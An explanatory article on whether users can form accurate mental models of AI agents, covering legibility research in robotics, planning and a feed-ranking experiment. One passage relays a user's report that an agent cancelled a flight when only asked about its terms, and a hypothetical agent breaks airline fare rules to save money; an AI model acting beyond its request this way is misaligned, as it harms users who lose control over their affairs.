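# Legibility of AI Agent Behaviour: Whether Users Can Form Accurate Mental Models of How an Agent Decides

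## What an AI agent is and what a mental model of one is

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions over several steps. The term now usually means a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) connected to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. An agent's behaviour is legible to the extent that its users can work out, from using it, what it will do, why, and where it will fail. Research on legibility draws on cognitive psychology, human-computer interaction, robotics and machine learning.

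Take a traveller whose airline has just cancelled her flight. She has an agent with access to her email and her payment card, and she tells it to rebook "as cheaply as is reasonable". A human assistant could act on that sentence, and so can a current agent, but it leaves nearly everything open. Before she puts her phone away, the traveller would want to foresee:

- Which trade-offs the agent makes. The cheapest seat may leave at five in the morning, land two hours out of town or cost extra once she adds a suitcase. The airline may also owe her a free seat on a later flight, which saves the whole fare and loses her a day.
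- When it asks. One agent might come back with a question at $40 over the original price, another at $400, another never.
- When it spends, and whether it can undo the purchase afterwards.
- How it fails. It could misread a date in the confirmation email, buy the new ticket and never claim the refund on the old one, or report a booking that did not go through.

Delegation of this sort is ordinary in late 2026. OpenAI sells personal agents called Dots. At their launch in September, it promised that they would handle tasks including travel arrangements (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). On 2 December, it extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan. Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects.

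For now, a Dot does not buy anything on its own judgement. The user reviews the items and the total, picks the card and approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The payment feature is open to US subscribers on both plans (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). The traveller in the example goes further and lets her agent pay without asking. Steele reports that OpenAI's eventual goal is also to give its agents more control.

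Airlines disagree about whether to let AI agents book flights. UK customers of easyJet can authorise Muse, Meta's rival to Dots, to book trips, according to Airways Magazine's *easyJet Says Muse Can Book Trips With Customer Approval*. United Airlines bans AI bots from booking flights, citing unintended purchases and the exposure of personal data, according to WKNO FM's *United Airlines bans AI bots from booking flights* (2026). In a survey described in Realtid's Swedish report *AI ska boka om ditt flyg* (2026), most travellers were content to let an AI search for cheap tickets but wanted to decide for themselves when it came to paying.

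### The parts of an agent

*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an autonomous system that perceives its environment and takes actions to achieve goals. A language model alone only turns input into output, mostly text into text. It becomes an agent when engineers build it into software that supplies memory, planning, tools and ways of acting.

In the rebooking agent, the model does what looks like thinking. The developer gives it standing instructions, which customers often never see, and the traveller adds her request. The tools are programs the model can call, in this case an inbox search, a browser and a payment service. Memory is text that the software keeps between sessions, such as a note that she dislikes early flights.

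These parts work together in a loop. The software sends the model all the text so far, including the standing instructions, the request, stored notes and descriptions of the tools. The model then produces either a message to the traveller or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "search the inbox for the cancellation notice". The software runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. The model might open the airline's website on the next pass and compare fares on the one after that. The loop ends when the model produces a final message. A Dot has all of these parts. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, lists a model (GPT-6 Astra), a cloud computer for each Dot, connections to more than 4,000 apps and continual learning from the user's feedback.

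No code in that loop defines "reasonable". The model interprets the word anew on each run, based on its training and the text accumulated so far, so a stored note or an oddly worded email can change whether it chooses a six-hour layover or a more expensive direct flight. Most such systems also pick each word partly at random, so two identical requests can produce different itineraries.

An agent's behaviour still has regularities. Its decision logic is the set of regularities that link its situation and instructions to what it does, whatever computation produces them. Ordinary software enforces some of these. For instance, a payment from a Dot always waits for a security check. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) states this rule, and a user can learn it in a minute. Other regularities come from the model, and nobody has written them down, such as how much extra money the agent will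 spend to spare its user a night in an airport. The user has to learn that from experience.

The traveller therefore has to learn how the agent behaves, not how the model inside it does. Zhang and colleagues stress that complex behaviour such as negotiation rarely comes from the model alone, but arises when the model is part of a larger system and interacts with people and other programs. Two companies can use the same model to build agents that behave quite differently. The model behind an agent can also change while the agent keeps its name and cartoon face. Forlini reports that in November 2026 OpenAI began routing Dots' tasks to different models that need less computing power than the original. What the traveller learned about her agent in October may no longer hold in December.

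### Traces and internals

As the loop runs, it leaves a trace, which records the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, and any reasoning the model wrote out where someone can see it. The trace of the rebooking would show the inbox search, the list of fares, perhaps a line ruling out the dawn departure, then the payment and the confirmation number. Developers can usually open the full trace, but customers may get something shorter, like the "Recent Activity" screen that Voorhees found in his Dot during launch week (*OpenAI's Dots*, 2026).

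The model's internals lie beneath the trace and include its weights and activations. The weights are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. They don't change while the agent works. The activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes from those weights for a particular input, so an email about a cancelled flight produces different activations from an email about a delayed one.

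Attention is one step in that computation. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it scores the tokens up to that point for relevance, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and combines information from those tokens in those proportions. The table of these proportions is called an attention pattern. At the word "reasonable", a model might draw heavily on "cheaply" and only a little on "rebook". A large model repeats this step many times, in parallel and in successive layers, and the patterns differ.

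These numbers contain no readable entry for a willingness to pay $80 to avoid a night flight. Zhang and colleagues note that as models have grown more complex, it has become hard to pinpoint which components trigger which behaviour. How much specialists can learn by looking inside a model, compared with watching what it does, is a large and separate question. The traveller cannot look inside, so she has only the agent's conduct, its messages and whatever part of the trace the product displays.

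### Mental models, functional and structural

She uses that material to build a mental model, an internal picture of a system that a person uses to predict and explain what it does. Two works from 1983 did much to popularize the term. In his book *Mental Models*, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird argued that people reason by building a small model of a situation in their heads and drawing the conclusion from it, rather than by applying rules of logic, as older theories held. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, applied the idea to machines. He wrote that people form models of the things they interact with, and that these models give "predictive and explanatory power for understanding the interaction" (quoted in the University of Porto lecture slides *Mental Models*). Norman recognized that these models could be flawed. He observed, for example, that users of pocket calculators would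 press the clear key several times when once was enough.

*Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a review from the late 1980s, describes a mental model as knowledge sufficient for a user to try out actions mentally before choosing one. The traveller does this when she predicts that asking for "cheap" without naming an airport will probably land her at the distant one, and so names the airport.

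The same review distinguishes this from rote learning. Many users of one university computer system could print a file only because they had memorised two nearly meaningless lines of commands. Users can easily form the same habit with agents. A user who ends every request with "check with me before paying", because it worked once, is following a recipe and may have no model of the agent. The recipe fails when the agent waives her refund by accepting a travel voucher on her behalf, without checking first because no payment is involved.

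A functional model of a system covers what it does in response to a user's actions, while a structural model covers how it works inside. For a home thermostat, the functional model is that setting the dial to 20 degrees brings the room to about 20 degrees. The structural model is that a switch compares the room's temperature with the dial setting and turns the furnace on or off, and that in a simple system the furnace has only one strength. For most purposes the functional model is enough. Norman, in *The Psychopathology of Everyday Things*, held that people need to know how controls relate to outcomes but can do without the physics until something goes wrong. The University of California, Irvine course notes *Mental models* likewise match functional models to everyday use and structural ones to breakdowns, and add that a structural model is hard to acquire from use alone.

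People usually form a folk theory of how a thing works inside, which is an informal account not based on expert knowledge. In 1986, the anthropologist Willett Kempton reported that many Americans thought of a thermostat as a valve, like the knob on a gas stove, so that a higher setting would make the furnace burn harder. Someone who believes this will try to warm a cold house faster by setting the dial higher than the temperature they want, which does not work. But the valve theory also implies that a higher setting uses more fuel over a winter, which is true. A folk theory can be wrong about the mechanism and still predict well in some situations.

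An agent can act on a question as well as an order, though users may naturally assume that questions are safe. That assumption holds for search engines, and mostly for people. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) relays a complaint, based on a user's post on X, about the personal agent Instinct. The user asked it to look up a flight's cancellation terms, and it allegedly cancelled the flight. If the account is accurate, the user's functional model failed, and earlier use may have given no warning that it would. A rough structural model would have helped. Anyone who knows that the loop can turn any text, including a question, into a tool call has a reason to check which tools the agent can use before asking. Users can understand the loop, the tools and the permissions without knowing anything about weights.

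### Behavioural legibility

Behavioural legibility is the degree to which given users, from dealing with an agent, can form a mental model that predicts it correctly in a given range of situations. (Roboticists give "legibility" a narrower, formal sense, which concerns how early an observer can infer a robot's goal from its movement.)

The definition rests on prediction because an outsider can check a prediction. The traveller may well say she understands her agent, but a better test is whether she can predict if it will choose the $90 flight with the layover or the $140 direct one. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, describes a similar task as a promising way to study mental models, in which people predict what the AI will determine and researchers interview them afterwards. When an agent's choices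 vary from run to run, the best available prediction is a probability, so a user who expects the direct flight about two times in three may understand the agent well.

A user can feel at ease with an agent without being able to predict what it will do. Voorhees wrote that his Dot asked for access to new tools only as tasks required them, at a pace that let him get comfortable with allowing it more. His account describes growing trust, but it doesn't show whether he could have predicted what the Dot would do with the access. A legible agent can also make poor decisions. One that always buys the lowest fare, whatever the hour, is very easy to predict but may book flights at times that don't suit the user.

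An agent's legibility also depends on the users and the situations, so it makes little sense to call an agent legible without specifying both. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* criticised writers on mental models for repeatedly leaving such things out, and noted that a programmer may understand a piece of software very differently from someone who has never programmed. The developers of the rebooking agent wrote its standing instructions, can test it on thousands of bookings and can read whole traces, so they may predict its behaviour well. A customer who has seen four bookings, each through a short summary, may predict the same agent's behaviour badly.

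Conversely, a customer whose preferences the agent has stored for months may predict its choices for her better than an engineer who has never seen those notes. But six short domestic rebookings teach her little about how the agent will handle a missed connection abroad that involves a visa rule and an airline offering vouchers. According to the review, the understanding people use in routine tasks may also differ from the one they fall back on when recovering from an error, so a user who predicts her agent correctly for weeks of ordinary errands can still misjudge it when an airline cancels her flight.

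## Four senses in which behaviour can be understandable

Someone who watches an agent at work may know what it is after and have no idea what it will do next. Someone else may foresee every step and never learn the purpose. Both could fairly say that they understand the agent. Researchers have four terms for keeping such cases apart:

- *Goal legibility*: an observer can infer the agent's goal from the first part of its action.
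- *Predictability*: an observer who already knows the goal can foresee the actions.
- *Explicability*: the agent's plan is close to the plan the observer expected of it.
- *Simulatability*: a person can work out what the system will produce from a given input.

Goal legibility and predictability got their mathematical form in research on robot arms. Explicability comes from automated planning, and simulatability from machine learning.

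### Inferring the goal from the movement

Suppose a robot and a person are clearing a table, and the robot starts to reach toward two bottles that stand close together. The person wants to know early which bottle it is going for, so as to take the other. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) pointed out that the person must infer the goal from the action, which is easier when motion is legible. Motion is predictable when it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. They argued that legibility and predictability are different properties and often conflict, though many roboticists had assumed that a robot moving as expected would automatically make its intentions clear.

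Reaching for one of two bottles on a table illustrates the conflict. People expect a hand to move straight to its target, but for most of a straight reach, the hand could be heading for either bottle. A hand that swings wide to the right shows early which bottle it is reaching for, but few people would have predicted that path.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give a formula for what the observer will infer. They assume that people expect agents to be efficient. Every path has a cost, such as its length, and the observer treats a path as exponentially less likely the more it costs. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives the probability of each goal G once the observer has seen part of the path:

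$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(-\text{cost so far} - \text{best remaining cost to } G)}{\exp(-\text{best total cost to } G)} \times P(G)$$

P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The fraction measures the detour, which is how much further it is to G by way of the path seen so far than by the best route from the start. The fraction is 1 with no detour and e⁻², or about 0.14, with a detour of 2 units.

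Take a warehouse robot that moves on a square grid at a cost of 1 per move. Shelf A is two columns to the right and three rows up, and shelf B is two columns to the left and three rows up. Both are 5 moves away, and the observer thinks them equally likely. After two moves, the formula gives:

| First two moves | Moves left to A | Moves left to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| up, up | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
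| up, right | 3 | 5 | 0.88 |
| right, right | 3 | 7 | 0.98 |

In the middle row, going to A takes 2 + 3 = 5 moves, which is no detour, so A gets a weight of 1. Going to B would take 2 + 5 = 7 moves, a detour of 2, so B gets 0.135. The probability of A is 1 / 1.135, or 0.88.

All three openings lie on a shortest route to A, so on this grid the robot can make its goal clear without taking a longer route. In open space the only shortest path is the straight line, so a robot hand has to leave that line to make its goal clearer.

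Dragan and Srinivasa score a whole movement by averaging the probability of the true goal over time, giving more weight to the early part. When a program searches for the highest-scoring path, the hand bulges away from the wrong object. Animators have long exaggerated movement for the same purpose, but nobody had programmed the robot to exaggerate. If the target is the middle of three objects in a row, the straight reach is already the most legible, because a swing to either side would suggest a neighbour.

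The formula's weakness is that it compares A only with B. On the grid, a robot that drives ten columns to the right, far past shelf A, has made a detour of 16 for A and 20 for B, yet the formula still gives A a probability of 0.98. A person watching would more likely decide that the robot was broken or going somewhere else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the cost of the path and rely on the formula only below that cap, in what they call a trust region. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) describe a more general remedy, which is to give the imagined observer an extra hypothesis that none of the others explains what they are seeing.

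### Experiments with people

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the theory on 432 people recruited online. Participants watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human whose head was out of the frame to hide their gaze. Each character reached for one of two neighbouring objects, either directly or in an exaggerated curve.

To measure predictability, the researchers named the target, asked people to draw the path they expected, and had them rate from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. The direct path scored 0.8 points higher on average. Dragan and Srinivasa report this advantage for the dot and the human, though the p-value they print for the human, 0.28, is far too high to support it and may be a misprint. They found no advantage for HERB. When they asked five more people how HERB would reach, they got five different answers. One person thought its hand was so big that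 it would knock over the other object, another that it would move one joint at a time, and a third that it would push against the other object as a prop. The formula depends on what observers count as efficient, and they didn't agree on that for an unfamiliar machine.

To measure legibility, the researchers told other participants to stop the video as soon as they knew the target. On a score that combined speed and correctness, the curved path averaged 6.75 and the direct path 5.73, while random guessing would give 2.5. Both results were in the direction the theory predicted, but the effects were small, with the choice of path accounting for about 2% of the variation in each.

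A second experiment, with 320 people, tested seven degrees of exaggeration in the dot's movement. Legibility rose until the cost cap reached 40 and then levelled off. Dragan and Srinivasa had expected it to fall at the most extreme setting, 320. It didn't, apparently because most viewers stopped the video at the first big swing and never judged the rest. So they showed 90 more people the whole first half of the movement before asking where the dot was heading. These viewers were more confident and more often right at 40 than at either extreme, and those who saw the most exaggerated path were more likely to think the dot was heading for neither target.

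The idea carries over to agents that make a series of decisions. Li's review *The Legibility Methods in Agent Systems* (2026) cites an online guessing game by Faria, Melo and Paiva. People named the agent's goal correctly 70% of the time when it pursued the best strategy and 85% of the time when it also tried to be legible, and their average time fell from 18.2 to 15.7 seconds. Dragan's *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015) found that legible and predictable motion improved performance, as well as people's trust and comfort, in a physical task shared by a person and a robot.

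In the laboratory tasks, observers chose among a few candidate goals, but users of a software agent seldom have such a list. If the traveller's rebooking agent opens the airline's cancellation page, the traveller can't tell from that alone whether the agent is checking the terms or cancelling the flight.

### Doing what people expect, or explaining

A planning program takes a description of a situation, a goal and a set of possible actions, and searches for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University studies what happens when the person watching has a different description in mind. Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish two models. The agent's own model covers its starting situation, its goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. The person's model of the agent covers the same things and may be wrong about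 any of them.

An agent's plan is explicable, then, to the extent that it is close to some plan the person would have expected, where "close" may mean a similar cost or similar actions. Researchers first measured this by asking people. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015), the measure depends on whether people can attach a task to each of the agent's actions. In *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016), people mark each action as expected or not, and the measure is the share marked as expected. The two measures differ because, as Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues object in *Explicability?* (2018), someone can see what an action is for without having expected it.

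Chakraborti and colleagues also separate explicability from predictability. In the warehouse grid, there are ten shortest routes to shelf A. A person who knows the goal and expects an efficient robot would find any of them normal, so all ten are explicable, but she can't tell in advance which one the robot will take. If it starts with "up, up", three shortest routes remain, but if it starts with "right, right", only one does, and she can foresee the rest. In this account, the robot is more predictable when the person can imagine fewer ways for it to finish. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) uses the probability of a given continuation instead of a count.

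A plan can also be predictable without being explicable. A robot with a protruding arm might take a longer route to avoid hitting a wall. A person watching would not have expected the detour, but once the robot has started it, there may be only one way to continue.

The two groups use "predictability" a little differently. For Dragan and Srinivasa, a movement is predictable if it matches what someone who knows the goal would expect, which is close to what Kambhampati's group calls explicability. The two groups' meanings coincide when the observer has a single path in mind, as with a hand reaching for a bottle, but differ when the observer has several in mind.

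An agent whose best plan would look odd has two options. It can follow a plan the person expects, even if that costs more, or it can keep its own plan and tell the person something that makes it look sensible. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, work through a small case with a real robot called Fetch, which has to carry a block to another place. Its plan has four steps:

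1. Pick up the block.
2. Tuck in the arm.
3. Move.
4. Put down the block.

Fetch has to tuck its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple over, and one action does both. Someone who doesn't know the robot expects a plan with only three steps, because tucking in the arm looks pointless. The robot can't follow that plan, but it can tell her that moving requires a tucked arm. Once she adds that to her model, the three-step plan no longer works, and the best plan she can find also has four steps.

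The explanation leaves out the crouching, so the four-step plan can look wrong again later. Suppose she learns from the manual that Fetch must also crouch before moving. She still doesn't know that tucking lowers the body, so she expects a separate crouching step that the plan doesn't include. A longer explanation avoids this by telling her that moving requires crouching and that tucking makes the robot crouch. Once she knows those two facts, nothing else she learns about the robot can make the plan look worse than an alternative. Chakraborti and colleagues call the short version minimally complete and the long one minimally monotonic.

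People seem to explain plans in much the same way. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, an experimental follow-up by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), participants had to justify a route through a damaged building to a teammate with an outdated map. Most participants with no length limit corrected every difference between the maps, while most of those told to be brief gave only the corrections needed to make the route look best.

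The same study measured what it costs a robot to behave as expected. Another 27 people looked at routes a robot proposed through the building and judged whether each was the best possible. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and could pay 5 for an explanation, which took the form of corrections to their map. Most of those who asked for one then judged correctly. The averages were:

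| Kind of route | Cost to the robot | Map corrections needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the robot's accurate map | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| Best on the person's outdated map | 16 | none |

Doing what people expected took the robot almost three times as much effort. The compromise routes needed shorter explanations, but participants requested explanations for them about as often as for the robot's own best routes, because both looked wrong on their map. They asked about the fully expected routes less often, but still about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to a scoring system that rewarded caution and to the effort of checking a route by eye. The comparison includes only 25 cases with compromise routes and 40 with expected ones.

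Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, describe a planner that makes this trade-off while it searches for a plan. The planner requires a model of what the person believes. In the building study, the robot had the participant's map. A company with millions of customers would have to estimate each customer's mental model of its agent, and people's expectations about tasks vary so much that an average across many people may fit few of them.

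### Working out the output

Simulatability comes from a different line of research, on programs that do things like classify images or score loan applications. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton called a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, go through every calculation that leads to the output. Anyone can do this with a rule such as "admit the patient if the temperature is above 39 degrees". Lipton stressed that a model's size matters more than its type, so an enormous decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

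Large language models fall far short of this standard. A model with 100 billion weights, all in use, needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. At one operation per second, a person would need more than 6,000 years to do them.

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed a more practical test in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say what change to the input would produce a different one. (In later work on counterfactual simulatability, the person instead predicts the model's answer to a changed input.) Only the person's answers matter, so someone can pass with a functional model alone, without knowing any of the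 weights.

Behavioural legibility is close to forward simulation, except that the user has learned from dealing with the agent and may have no explanation of its behaviour. It is also broader than predictability in the roboticists' sense, because users often have to predict what an agent will do before they know exactly what it is trying to achieve. The traveller who said "as cheaply as is reasonable", for example, also has to predict how the agent will interpret that phrase.

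### What it will do, why, and where it fails

A user can know what an agent will do, why it will do it, or where it goes wrong without necessarily knowing the others.

Suppose the traveller's agent has avoided evening flights six times in a row, and she correctly predicts that it will do so again. She may still not know why. It may have stored a note that she likes to be home for dinner, or the evening fares may have been higher each time. Both explanations fit the six bookings, but they lead to different predictions when a cheap evening flight appears, so knowing why helps her mainly in situations she hasn't seen before.

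She can also know why the agent acts without being able to predict what it will do. She may be sure that it is trying to save her money, but she can't say which of forty flights it will choose because she hasn't seen the fares.

Asking why an agent acted can mean asking for its goal, for a fact that settled the decision, or for the computation that produced it. Goal legibility concerns only the goal, and Fetch's explanations to its user supply facts about what actions require. Neither shows how the computation works.

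Knowing where an agent fails means knowing its error boundary, the line between the cases it handles correctly and those it gets wrong. The traveller may have noticed that her agent sometimes confuses the date when a flight leaves just after midnight. She can't say which date it will pick next time, but she knows which bookings to check. She may also predict, correctly, that the agent will book a 40-minute connection at an airport she has never used, but not realise that 40 minutes is too short. She would then pass a forward-simulation test on that booking but would still miss her flight. To spot the error she needs to know the right answer, and people often delegate a task because they don't know it.

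### Hard cases

When a strong chess engine plays an average club player, the player knows who will win but can't predict the engine's moves. If she could, she could play as well as it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argued in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) that one can be confident the champion Garry Kasparov will win without knowing how. The player knows the engine's goal, and its error boundary is easy to state because it hardly ever loses to humans. But she may not understand the purpose of a particular move at all. Dragan and Srinivasa's method of inferring a purpose would require her to estimate the best continuation for each plan the engine might have, and she doesn't play well enough to do that. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge in their taxonomy that nearly all the related planning research assumed perfectly rational observers. Whether the engine counts as legible depends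 on whether the user wants to predict the result or the next move.

A random-number generator presents nearly the opposite problem. Most computers produce "random" numbers by a fixed rule. A toy version multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and so on. The numbers look haphazard to anyone who doesn't know the rule, but anyone who does can work out the next one with a pencil, so the generator is simulatable in Lipton's strict sense. An observer could also memorise this sequence, which repeats after 16 numbers, but the sequences of serious generators are far too long for that. Even someone who knows exactly how a fair die works can only give each face a probability of one in six. Predictions about an agent that picks its words partly at random are limited in the same way.

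The agent may also have a plain goal but reach it by surprising means. The traveller needs to get to Lisbon cheaply, and the agent buys a return ticket, intending to leave the second half unused, because it costs less than a one-way fare. She knew the goal but didn't foresee the purchase, and given what she knows about air fares, it looks like a mistake. One sentence about how airlines price tickets would make the purchase explicable but not acceptable, since some airlines forbid the practice and she may not want to break their rules to save $60. An explanation of the kind Kambhampati's group studies shows that a plan is best by the agent's own criteria. If those criteria give no weight to breaking an airline's rules, she can understand the plan and still want the agent to drop it.

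An agent that refuses every request is the easiest to predict. After a few tries, a user can simulate it and knows its error boundary, since it fails at every request it ought to fulfil. But its behaviour carries no information about its goal, because it would refuse whatever the goal was. She can't tell from the refusals whether it is broken, lacks a permission or is following a developer's instruction. Near-constant behaviour can also make a user's understanding look better than it is. If an agent refuses 95 requests in 100, someone who always predicts a refusal will be right 95% of the time but wrong about every request the agent acts on.

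## How people learn an agent's behaviour, and when they can

The traveller has to learn most of her agent's decision logic from what it does. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) draw on Johnson-Laird and Norman to divide this learning into three stages. People recognise which factors a system responds to, combine them into a mental model, and use the model to predict the system's behaviour. The stages repeat because the system's response shows people whether they were right and gives them something new to notice.

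Suppose the traveller's first two confirmations show low fares, and she concludes that the agent buys the cheapest ticket. On the third trip, the agent skips a 5 a.m. flight and pays $30 more for one at 9 a.m. She now thinks it buys the cheapest ticket for a flight after 7 a.m., and she will find out on the fourth trip whether she is right.

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, turned a similar loop into a computer program that predicts what a person or robot will do next. A language model writes many short rules that might explain the behaviour so far, and the program reweights them according to the actions it has observed:

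$$P(\text{rule} \mid \text{actions so far}) \;\propto\; P(\text{rule}) \times P(\text{action}_1 \mid \text{rule}) \times P(\text{action}_2 \mid \text{rule}) \times \dots$$

The method gives shorter rules a higher starting probability. Each rule assigns a high probability to the action it predicts and divides the rest among the other actions, so one unexpected action makes a rule less likely without eliminating it.

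Suppose each of the traveller's trips offers three flights, and each rule assigns a probability of 0.9 to the flight it predicts and 0.05 to each of the other two. She initially thinks the shorter rule is twice as likely as the longer one.

| Trip | What the agent buys | "Cheapest" | "Cheapest after seven" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 and 2 | The cheapest flight, which leaves at noon | 0.67 | 0.33 |
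| 3 | The 9 a.m. flight, although the 5 a.m. one costs less | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 4 | The same choice again | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The first two trips don't help her choose between the rules, because both rules predicted the same flight.

Jha and colleagues built their program to help machines predict people. In a simple grid world, it predicted people's moves about as well as other people could. This doesn't show that people make the same calculations as the program, but Jha and colleagues cite psychological research in which people often see others as following a script, without attributing deeper beliefs or goals to them.

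### Available, compact and aligned

Learning can fail at any stage of the loop. Popowski and colleagues derive one condition from each stage, and propose that people can accurately predict an algorithm if and only if it meets all three:

- *Available*: the concept behind the algorithm comes readily to the user's mind in that setting. Sorting a social media feed by likes is available, because every post displays its likes and people expect feeds to use them. Sorting it by how many bananas each author ate that day is not.
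- *Compact*: the user can hold the behaviour in mind as one idea. Likes, views and reposts can merge into "engagement", but likes minus toxicity plus recency stays a list.
- *Aligned*: when the user applies the concept herself, she gets the same answers as the algorithm. People who disagree about what is funny will disagree with a humour detector too. (AI researchers more often use "alignment" for the fit between a system's goals and human values, which is a different matter.)

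All three depend on the user as well as the algorithm. For example, a filter that removes whatever US hate speech law doesn't protect may be compact to a specialist in that law but a jumble to everyone else.

None of the conditions depends on how much computation the algorithm does. A neural network that tells cats from dogs may have millions of weights, but nearly everyone can predict its answers. If a network separates American crows from common ravens, the concept is not available, because most people won't think of the distinction. A network that flags ten dog breeds with nothing in common isn't compact, and a cat detector that often makes mistakes isn't aligned.

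### The experiment

Popowski and colleagues recruited 1,250 people in the United States and assigned each of them to one of 25 algorithms for ranking a feed, about 50 people per algorithm. The feed consisted of political posts from Twitter/X, with their text, dates and counts of likes, views, replies and reposts. Nobody told the participants how the algorithm sorted it. They went through three phases:

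1. *Exposure.* They studied a feed for at least a minute. It began with six posts that the algorithm ranked high and six that it ranked low, and they could add more.
2. *Training.* They saw ten pairs of posts, chose which one the algorithm would rank higher, and learned after each choice whether they were right.
3. *Test.* They did the same for 30 more pairs without feedback, earning a bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer beyond the fifteenth.

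Random guessing would score 50%. Each pair contained one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth, so the two were always ranked far apart. Afterwards, participants described in their own words how they thought the algorithm worked.

The researchers chose the algorithms to cover every combination of the three conditions. Five met them all, and twenty failed at least one. Some examples:

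| The algorithm sorts by | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of likes | yes | yes | yes |
| Writing quality, as rated by the language model GPT-4o | yes | yes | yes |
| Likes minus 20 times reposts, all divided by views | yes | no | yes |
| Commas as a share of all punctuation | no | yes | yes |
| Number of likes, with some ranks swapped at random | yes | yes | no |
| A mix of pronouns, word length and punctuation, with random swaps | no | no | no |

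Participants averaged 85% on the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% on the other twenty. The average scores for the two groups of algorithms didn't overlap. Participants averaged 79.6% on the hardest of the five and 61.6% on the easiest of the twenty. In the statistical model, meeting all three conditions significantly improved scores, but meeting only one or two gave no detectable benefit.

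The researchers also compared each participant's description with the real algorithm. Only 133 people gave one that matched strongly or completely, and 125 of those had an algorithm that met all three conditions. Popowski and colleagues report this as 61% of participants with such algorithms, against less than 1% of the others. With about 50 people per algorithm, 125 would be closer to half than to 61%, but either figure is far above the rate for the others. The difficulty lay in working out the algorithm rather than applying it, since people whose description matched completely went on to predict 97.5% of the pairs correctly.

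Participants who didn't find it relied on what they already believed about feeds. Where engagement played no part in the ranking, 44% of participants still thought it did, and 19% wrongly included the time of posting. Just over half of all participants settled on a single feature. Others started with one and added more after getting some practice questions wrong. They ended up with descriptions like "something to do with views, retweets and the date", which didn't specify how the features combined. Some combination of the features would fit almost any ranking, so such a theory is hard to refute and of little use for prediction.

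### Why a comma count can be harder to predict than a language model

Participants predicted the ranking of posts by writing quality, as rated by GPT-4o, at least 79.6% of the time. They predicted the ranking by share of commas at most 61.6% of the time, even though a post's share of commas is far simpler to calculate than GPT-4o's rating.

Someone who reads a feed sorted by writing quality will almost certainly notice that the posts at the top make an argument and the ones at the bottom are scraps. She judges writing whenever she reads, and school taught her to treat good writing as a single quality. But she doesn't count commas, so if the feed is sorted by the share of punctuation marks that are commas, she can read it for an hour without noticing the pattern. The comma ranking is simulatable in Lipton's sense, because she could apply the rule perfectly if someone told her what it was.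 People rarely learn it from behaviour, though a few participants did guess it.

An algorithm isn't predictable just because it uses a language model. GPT-4o also rated posts for how much they mentioned time, and participants predicted that ranking correctly in only slightly more than 60% of cases, because people don't expect a political feed to rank posts that way. Language models help because they can apply everyday concepts such as "well written" or "factual" roughly as people do. Before such models, programmers had to approximate these concepts with things a computer could count.

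### How far the "if and only if" holds

Popowski and colleagues decided for themselves whether each algorithm met each condition, and gave a short argument for each verdict. For example, they called a ranking by achievement available because people often talk about others showing off their successes online. Another team might have disagreed. For later work, they propose a better measure, which is to ask people what rules might sort such a feed and count how often each rule comes up. The results also suggest that algorithms can meet the conditions to different degrees, because participants predicted the ranking by likes significantly better than the other four rankings that met all three conditions.

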